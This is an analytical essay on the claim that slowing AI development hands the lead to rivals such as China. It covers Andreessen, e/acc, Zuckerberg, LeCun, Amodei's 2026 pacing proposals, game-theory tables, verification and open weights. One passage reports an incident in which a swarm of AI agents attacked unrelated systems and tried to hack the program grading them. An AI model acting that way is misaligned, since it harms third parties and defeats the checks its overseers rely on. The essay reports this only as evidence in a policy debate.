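# The argument that slowing AI development hands the lead to rivals: accelerationists and open-source advocates

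## The argument and the people who make it

Some opponents of slowing AI development argue that restraint hands the lead to rivals. On this view, a company or country that holds back stops only its own work, while competitors who never agreed to hold back carry on and eventually get ahead. In the American debate, the competitor is usually China. The argument became prominent in 2023, after an open letter proposing a six-month pause, and such proposals still divide the industry. In September 2026, Gonzalez reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

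In its plainest form the argument has four steps:

1. Restraint binds only those who accept it.
2. Rivals keep developing AI, or obtain it by copying or theft.
3. So the lead shrinks or passes to them.
4. A world in which they lead is worse than the risks of going on at speed.

If all four hold, whoever is ahead should not slow down. But not everyone associated with the argument asserts all four, and some are mainly arguing about whether companies should give their models away, which is a different question.

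### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers produce one by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network gives useful output. This requires compute, the processing power for training and running AI models.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers improve frontier models. A pause is a slowdown that stops improvement entirely for a set time. Either can be unilateral, meaning one company or country does it alone, or coordinated, meaning all the main developers do it together. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at the usual pace.

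Leads erode through diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. This happens when researchers publish their methods, when competitors copy or steal, and when others develop the same capability independently. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

Some developers deliberately speed up diffusion by releasing models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but many programmers dispute the label because a company can publish the weights while withholding the training data and attaching conditions to use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, wrote in July 2023 that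 Meta's Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing …*. A year later LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice on a Linux news site, called the claim that Llama is open source "debatable at best".

Closing a model and slowing its development are separate decisions. A company can develop models quickly and keep them closed, or develop them slowly and release each one openly. An argument against closing models is therefore not, by itself, an argument against slowing their development.

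### How the steps fit together

Step 1 is almost trivially true when the slowdown is unilateral. It is not by itself an objection to a coordinated slowdown, in which all the main developers accept the restraint. A defender would have to add that the developers would never all agree, or that some would agree and then cheat. Either claim may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

Step 2 combines two ways of keeping up. A rival with its own research program and compute can overtake a leader that pauses, but a rival that depends on copying can only catch up, because it then has nothing new to copy. If Chinese developers depend largely on copying American models, a pause in America would slow them too, and they would narrow the lead without taking it. So the more a defender of the argument relies on theft and copying, the weaker the case for the second half of step 3.

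Step 3's claim that "we would lose the lead" also depends on the size of the lead, the length of the slowdown and how much the rival relies on the leader's work. To use invented figures, suppose a country is twelve months ahead and pauses for six. If its rival keeps up its usual pace, the lead falls to six months. If the rival slows to half that pace because it had relied on the leader's work, the lead falls to nine months. A country with a three-month lead that pauses for six months against a full-speed rival ends up three months behind.

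Step 4 compares two dangers. Let *p* be the amount by which a slowdown raises the chance that the rival ends up ahead, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *q* be the amount by which the slowdown lowers the chance of a disaster caused by AI, and *D* the loss in that disaster. Leaving other effects aside, the step requires that *pL* be greater than *qD*. Someone who thinks the disaster is impossible sets *q* at zero, and then even a slight loss of lead is enough reason to reject the slowdown. Someone who takes the disaster seriously has to estimate all four quantities. Much of the disagreement over the argument comes from this difference, and it would remain even if everyone had the same view of China.

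Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, also object that delay forfeits cures and economic growth. That objection does not depend on there being a rival, and it could hold even if the four steps fail.

### The March 2023 letter

The early texts responded to the proposal in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's list of signatories includes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

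The signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", rather than asking anyone to stop alone. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators and a system for tracking large pools of computing power. They said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

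In the terms above, the letter proposes a coordinated pause with a government fallback, which step 1 alone does not rebut. The fallback is the weak point, because the letter names no country and leaves open how a moratorium in one country would reach a laboratory in another. It cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for collective restraint. A defender of the four steps can answer that a state would gain very little by secretly cloning people but might gain a great deal by secretly building better AI. The precedents show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it holds when a state could benefit greatly from breaking it.

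### Who asserts which step

Marc Andreessen co-founded the early web-browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He said in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels (quoted in Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay asserts all four steps of the argument. Andreessen holds that nobody could suppress AI without a world government policing every computer, that the Chinese Communist Party is developing it as a means of control, and that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk AI poses. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", which sets a large part of *q* at zero. He accepts that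 criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, and would counter this with existing law and with AI used for defense. His position seems to have changed little. In *American Dynamism* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he still names regulation and policy among the main barriers to progress.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and opposes limits on technological growth, especially in AI. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google and runs Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. He posted anonymously as "Based Beff Jezos", an account Andreessen once described as a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote as beff, derives the movement from thermodynamics and a distrust of central control, and makes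 no argument about China or other rival states. By December 2023, however, he was saying that ideologies of deceleration serve America's adversaries more than America, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. That claim condenses the first three steps of the argument.

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which has released its Llama models with open weights. His July 2024 essay argues against closing models, partly on the ground that foreign adversaries would steal closed ones anyway. This is a version of step 2, applied to a different question. His commercial stake is unusually plain. He has said that Apple's control over its own platform is a major reason he wants open AI, because Meta does not want to build on a system that a competitor owns. He has since qualified his position, citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human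 ability (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the statements described here. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* reports that he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete BS" and said that scaling up existing methods would not produce human-level intelligence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American developers with a strong open-weight model, LeCun took it as evidence that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, rather than as a Chinese victory over the United States. This view comes close to rejecting the national contest that steps 3 and 4 assume.

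| | Steps asserted about a slowdown | Rival chiefly in view | Danger from AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | All four | China; also large AI companies | Denies that AI will turn on people; accepts misuse |
| Verdon (e/acc) | The first three, with a different fourth | Any state or company far ahead of the rest | Expects markets to favor reliable systems |
| Zuckerberg | None directly; uses step 2 against closing models | Owners of closed platforms; states that steal models | Thought openness safer in 2024; more guarded in 2025 |
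| LeCun | None directly | Developers of closed models | Dismisses the threat to humanity |

All four men had money or position at stake. This does not make their argument wrong, but Andreessen brought motives into the dispute by writing that people employed to study AI risk are "paid to be doomers". The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's text, replied that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he grows richer as AI succeeds.

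### Two kinds of rival

The rivals in these texts are sometimes foreign states and sometimes large American companies, and fear of one supports different policies from fear of the other. The fear about companies is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Andreessen explains it with the example of Prohibition. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", campaigned for a ban on alcohol, and bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. In his account, people who sincerely fear AI are today's Baptists, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from licenses that newcomers could not obtain. His recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the largest American banks and which, he says, left them larger.

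The suspicion had some basis. Shin notes that Altman had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI in May 2023, a month before the essay appeared. But a company may ask for rules because it wants protection or because it believes the technology is dangerous, and the request looks the same in both cases. The charge of capture also applies only to rules that exempt the biggest developers or that only they can afford to follow. The 2023 letter, by contrast, proposed stopping the laboratories able to train something stronger than GPT-4.

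Foreign rivalry carries more weight with officials, at least in Andreessen's experience. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reports him as saying that the conversation changes once China comes up. But a government that thinks mainly about China has a reason to work closely with its few strongest companies and keep their models out of foreign hands, which is roughly what opponents of regulatory capture fear. Open weights weaken the hold of the large American companies, but Chinese laboratories can download them as easily as Americans can.

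Andreessen wants open models to be free of all regulatory barriers, and he also wants "absolute global dominance" for American and Western AI. Verdon saw the tension between these aims and sided with openness. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he rejected the idea that foreign competition justifies keeping AI behind closed doors, because he thinks America's advantage lies in the variety and adaptability of its free market. His fear of concentrated power extends to countries. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he called a huge gap in AI capability, whether between companies or between countries, the greatest danger, and he recommended spreading AI as widely as possible to prevent one. This is his fourth step in the table, and it conflicts with Andreessen's because absolute American dominance would create such a gap.

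## The claim that restraint slows only those who accept it

### Andreessen's case in 2023

Andreessen discusses China only near the end of his essay, which his firm, a16z, published on its website. He first rejects four fears: that AI will kill everyone, that its output will ruin society, that it will take all the jobs and that it will make inequality much worse. He accepts a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but tells those who would ban it for that reason that nobody can stop it. He writes that plutonium is hard to come by, but AI is "math and code", and anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers. He thinks the policing needed to stop it would leave no society worth protecting.

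Andreessen's argument works well against a ban on AI in general, but slowing the frontier is a narrower goal. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which few companies have, so a government could monitor those companies without monitoring everyone else's computers. His argument gets stronger the longer a halt lasts, because better methods and cheaper chips would gradually let more people train equally capable models, and the government would have to monitor them too.

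The claim is also hard to reconcile with the end of the essay. Andreessen writes that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, but then calls Chinese dominance of it the greatest risk. He could answer that older capabilities spread while the newest stay with whoever is ahead. That seems right, but it would mean that only a few developers have the newest capabilities, so a government could restrain work on them without policing every computer.

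Andreessen proposes to counter misuse with existing law and defensive AI. The law will not deter hostile governments, so his proposal relies mostly on defensive AI. Faster progress gives better tools to both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can put them to use. Andreessen doesn't address which side would gain more, which is the question that matters for how fast AI should be developed.

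He writes that the Chinese Communist Party intends to export its system of control through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps like TikTok. His answer is to win, the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War. Under his closing plan, large companies and startups would build as fast as they can, open source would spread without regulation, and governments would work with industry on defense and on securing Western dominance. He doesn't estimate how far ahead the United States was or how much a delay would reduce that lead.

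He saw the same contest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. But DeepSeek narrowed the gap while American companies were going at full speed. This is good evidence for step 2, that rivals keep developing AI, but it doesn't show how much more a slowdown would narrow the gap.

### What the e/acc texts say

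Verdon reached a similar conclusion without referring to China. In the 2022 notes, he starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and use it up. Verdon treats life as one product of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to the useful ones. On this view, growth is hard to stop because futures in which civilization captures more energy are more likely to occur.

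He argues against regulation by citing Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which he says holds that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In his view, rules that make everyone behave alike reduce this variance and so slow adaptation. He adds that regulators work from crude models and incomplete information, and that when those at the top of a hierarchy make mistakes, the whole system goes wrong.

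The notes contain no claim that limits handicap only cooperative Western countries. The closest they come is a prediction that an adaptive system will outperform a static one over a long enough time. Verdon's own example of control that is bound to fail is surveillance in the style of the Chinese Communist Party, which would make China the handicapped side, though a reader could also apply the prediction to a regulated America and an unregulated rival. His targets were mostly domestic. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, which diyhpl.us transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that he and his friends began by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, described e/acc as a movement for a renaissance in the West. Verdon himself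 most clearly linked e/acc to international rivalry in his December 2023 remark about America's adversaries.

The physics gives little help in judging a slowdown. A prediction about the very long run doesn't show whether six months of restraint would do harm. Fisher's theorem is about inherited differences in a breeding population, so applying it to an economy is an analogy. Even if the universe favors an outcome, it doesn't follow that people should want it. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because the patient's body will feed younger living things.

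The notes also bear on step 4. Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and that intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. For someone who holds this view, a future in which machines replace people might not count as a disaster. Andreessen puts the chance of such a disaster at nearly zero, while the notes leave the chance open and make the loss, *D*, look smaller.

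### When going fast is each side's best choice

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the danger each side has in mind. Suppose two equally advanced countries, A and B, each choose between slowing and racing. If one races while the other slows, the racer pulls ahead and gains 2, and the other loses 4. These numbers assume that falling behind a hostile power hurts more than leading it helps. Each country that races also adds an expected loss of *qD* to both, because a disaster from an uncontrolled AI system would spread beyond the builder's border. If both slow, each scores 0. The table gives A's scores, and B's are the mirror image.

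| Loss each racer adds for both (*qD*) | Both slow | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | Race, whatever B does |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −2 | Race, whatever B does |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Do the same as B |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | −9 | −10 | Slow, whatever B does |

If the only danger is what a rival would do with better AI, *qD* is 0. A then gains by racing if B slows, and protects itself by racing if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race, and neither ends up worse off than if both had slowed. Andreessen describes roughly this situation, and his advice is sound there.

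With *qD* at 1, each country still does best to race, but both finish at −2 when they could have had 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by breaking its word, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. With *qD* at 3, racing while the other side slows brings more danger than advantage. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each side can see that the other is keeping to it, though slowing alone is still A's worst outcome. If B races, A should slow down only with *qD* at 5.

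So the objection to slowing alone holds even if the risk of disaster is fairly large, but the objection to an agreed slowdown fails as soon as *qD* is above zero, because both countries then do better under an enforceable agreement. A defender could subtract the cures and growth that a slowdown would delay, and *qD* would then have to be higher to justify an agreement, but that is the separate objection about the harm of delay. As an argument about rivals, step 4 depends on Andreessen being right that AI will not escape human control.

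Some AI researchers also reason this way about their own work. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translated post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year. He continues because he thinks that if he held back, other companies would still develop models that end his career. He also does not trust Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, with permanent control of the best AI, much as Andreessen distrusts China.

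### Andreessen's reasons for dismissing extinction

Andreessen's main reason is that AI is not alive. He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival and that no similar process has shaped computer programs, so AI has no goals and will no more turn on people than a toaster will. He is right that we have no reason to expect a machine to have an animal's instincts. But developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and a system that does this well can cause harm along the way without being alive or hating anyone.

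There is now small-scale evidence that AI agents can pursue goals their operators did not give them, contrary to Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight, so the incident is far from showing that AI could kill everyone. Amodei estimates that a similar swarm could take over the internet in six to twelve months, but this is a forecast by someone arguing for a slowdown.

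He also says that people build, own and control AI. They do build and own it, but whether they will keep controlling it is the point in dispute, so he can't use it as a premise.

Andreessen's complaint that the fear is unscientific is stronger. He asks what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. In 2023 there weren't many good answers, and Amodei himself thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now test whether models deceive, cheat or attack other systems, and whether this becomes more or less common as models improve. If nobody could test whether AI is dangerous, *q* would be unknown, and Andreessen's argument works only if *q* is close to zero.

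### The dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei's essay, dated September 12, 2026, brought the head of a leading AI company into the dispute. He argued for slowing down because of the swarm incident and because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would not mean halting training.

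The plan had support inside the industry. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and that Elon Musk also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace development.

Amodei accepts much of the argument against slowing down when it comes to China. He holds that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He writes that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" because those projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they avoided them, could dominate democracies militarily. He later told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China refused to slow (Qi,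 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger has been asserted more than shown. A country could lead in chatbots and trail in drones or factories, and a small lead might vanish with the next release. He adds that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting while it still could, for example against Taiwan. If so, winning the race would also be dangerous, which step 4 leaves out.

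Donald Trump rejected the slowdown on September 13. He said that America was ahead, that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, though he allowed that guardrails were possible. Like Andreessen, he treated the danger as close to zero and the prize as very large. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said two days later that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Johnson was answering a stronger proposal than Amodei's, which did not include a moratorium.

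Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells many of the chips used to train AI models. At Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he spoke on the same stage as Amodei and said that the country needed no new laws and developers should run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He gave the same advice in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* and put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no laboratory is out of control, but a slowdown would probably also reduce Nvidia's sales.

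David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, took a different line. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability to keep them in check, without a system of government approval. He would probably not have invited two of the leading companies to slow down if he expected any American slowdown to hand the lead to China. His objection has more to do with regulatory capture, the other worry in Andreessen's essay.

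Beijing didn't welcome the plan either. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten its controls on chip sales to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called his essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-run Global Times that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it continues.

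Xiang's objection shows that the table, in which A and B start level, doesn't fit China, which starts behind. If both countries slowed, the one behind would stay behind and score −4. If it raced alone and drew level, it would lose only the expected harm from disaster, scoring −3 when *qD* is 3. It would therefore race unless the leader offered it something in exchange for slowing. Export controls make racing harder for China, but they also make agreement less attractive, and Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement.

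### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic had already explained in June why it wouldn't stop by itself. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Its condition for a pause, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that several well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" stop on the same terms.

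By the end of November the company had nonetheless held back a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and he describes two further steps, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*:

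- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this experimental.

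The delay is a unilateral slowdown by one of the leading companies, so the objection in step 1 applies to it directly. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay first weakens Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google, and it affects America's position against China only if those companies slow down as well. The waiting period is milder because it delays one use of a finished model, which the company can still sell.

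The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's precautions fall far short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. But he complains that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, makes its competitors race too.

### Agreement and verification

The main reply to Andreessen is that most people who want a pause don't want one side to stop alone. Under both the March 2023 letter and Anthropic's June proposal, laboratories would stop together, and two of the three parts of Amodei's plan are agreements. A defender of step 1 has to argue against such proposals that no agreement would hold.

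There is a serious case that restraint slows only those who accept it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, endorses the warning but describes the barriers to controlling the technology as "extraordinary".

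The missile precedent supports both sides of the argument. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors can count missiles and look for large data centers, which need a great deal of power and cooling, but they could easily miss a better training method, which may be a few pages of code. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem inside companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Doing the same between countries would require Beijing to let foreigners into its laboratories and Washington to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic and OpenAI.

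Imperfect verification can still be enough, though. In the game above, with *qD* at 3, A does better by slowing if it is more than 50 percent sure that B is really slowing, and with *qD* at 2.5, if it is more than 75 percent sure. The less dangerous a country thinks AI is, the better the inspections it will demand, and once *qD* falls below 2, no inspection is enough without penalties. So a government that shares Trump's view of the danger will find almost any agreement too weak to trust, while one that shares Amodei's could reasonably accept inspections that miss some cheating.

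## The claim that openness keeps a country ahead

Andreessen wants open-source AI to spread freely alongside the big companies' closed models. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun go further and argue that open release is itself a way to stay ahead of China. At first they were arguing about publishing model weights rather than slowing development, but they relied on a similar belief that holding something back doesn't stop a determined rival from getting it.

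### Zuckerberg's 2024 essay

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, together with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He disagreed with people who want American companies to close their models to keep them from China, writing that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies" (quoted in Time).

He reasons that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to protect them. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte thumb drive sold in shops. In his view, a world of closed models would therefore leave the best ones with a few big companies and hostile states, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He adds that America's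 advantage is decentralized, open innovation, so closing its models makes it more likely that America won't lead at all.

He also argues that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can keep smaller bad actors in check by running theirs on far more compute. He says Meta already protects its social networks this way.

The essay acknowledges that Meta gains from releasing Llama. Meta would avoid depending on a platform like Apple's, and it would benefit if other companies built tools and chips around Llama. It didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost less revenue by giving them away than OpenAI would. It had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its data center designs, because suppliers standardized on them. These are good reasons for Meta to publish whether or not America benefits.

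### Theft and publication

Zuckerberg's worry about security was reasonable. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and thought that stopping the most capable states would take years of work. The problem doesn't seem to have gone away. LeCun said this October that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

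But publishing a model guarantees that a rival gets it, while a thief may fail or arrive months late, and has to succeed again with every new model. Suppose a rival has a chance *s* of stealing a closed model, the rival's access to it would do harm *H*, and publishing it would bring the country a benefit *B*. Publishing is then worthwhile only if *B* is greater than (1 − *s*)*H*. If *H* is 10, the benefit need only exceed 1 when theft is 90 percent likely, but it has to exceed 5 if better security cuts that chance to 50 percent. Publication also gives the model to criminals and small states that could never have stolen it, which adds harm not counted in *H*.

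Developers can also make model weights harder to steal. Even if the weights fit on a thumb drive, the file is big enough for a company to notice when it leaves over a network, and Anthropic began limiting the flow of outgoing data in 2025. Protecting weights was one of the main reasons for Anthropic's six-week training delay this autumn. A short slowdown can therefore help protect a lead if the developer uses the time to improve security.

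Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from almost the same facts as Zuckerberg but reached the opposite conclusion. He wanted to fix the poor security that Zuckerberg's policy takes as given. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it would be disastrous if the Chinese Communist Party had it first, and that American laboratories were protecting their secrets badly. He wanted the laboratories to lock down their research methods as well as their weights, and the government to eventually take charge. He also thought a secure lead would give America time to work on safety at the critical moment, because a country whose models leak would risk its lead if it stopped to check them.

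Zuckerberg passes over a middle course, in which startups and universities use closed models through the developer's service. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, told a September 2023 hearing that researchers could still experiment with ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface, while the company set rules for its use and kept Chinese developers out (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). These users lack control, since the developer can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. That is a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than having no access to AI at all.

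### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix that big companies had invested in. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they weren't. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to Llama from users and in independent rankings. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, which a new research unit had rebuilt from scratch over nine months, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). Meta kept the new model closed. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6 percent the day Muse Spark was released.

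This failure probably has more to do with Meta than with openness. By August 2026, Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting "uncomfortably close to the American frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*). Zuckerberg was roughly right that open models would catch up but wrong that an American company would be leading them, and that mistake matters more for an argument about keeping America ahead.

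The comparison with Linux is also weaker than it looks. Programmers around the world send improvements to Linux, and everyone who uses it gets them. People who download a model can adapt it, but they can't easily merge their changes into the next one, because the developer usually trains it from scratch at enormous cost. Meta can learn from what outsiders publish about Llama, but so can its competitors.

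Zuckerberg had always qualified his support for open release. He said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to release a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company had begun to glimpse its systems improving themselves and would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, about eight months later.

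Then Meta turned back toward openness. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised the weights of its best model, Muse Spark 1.2. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters and a license that puts some limits on commercial use. The title compares the model only with other US models, so Chinese ones may be more capable. Meta gave it extra safety training because open weights carry particular risks, though anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards out.

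### What Zuckerberg argued in 2026

Zuckerberg published the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the day Muse Glimmer came out. In it, he finally applies the argument about rivals to slowing down. He writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months, that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at serious risk. He also asserts step 4, that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific issue that comes up in developing it. He doesn't estimate either side of that comparison.

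He does allow that if American laboratories get more than a few months ahead, taking extra time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". That is close to Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by the amount of their lead, so the two men disagree mainly about how big the lead is and how serious the risks are.

The high value he puts on two months weakens his case for openness. In 2024 he argued that publishing a model gives away no massive advantage because competitors are close behind anyway. But if two months are incredibly valuable, so are the newest weights, and publishing them hands rivals the advantage he wants to protect. Meta avoided some of this difficulty by keeping Muse Spark closed for six months before publishing a version of it. If a country's companies all published their best models immediately, the country would have almost no lead in models for a slowdown to lose.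 Its remaining advantages would be in chips, data centers and how well its businesses use AI.

Zuckerberg wants to keep the export controls on chips, which he says have slowed foreign laboratories. Such controls can be compatible with open release, because a rival that downloads a model still needs chips to serve millions of users or train a successor. But Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop Macs, so controls on data center chips won't stop a small group from using it.

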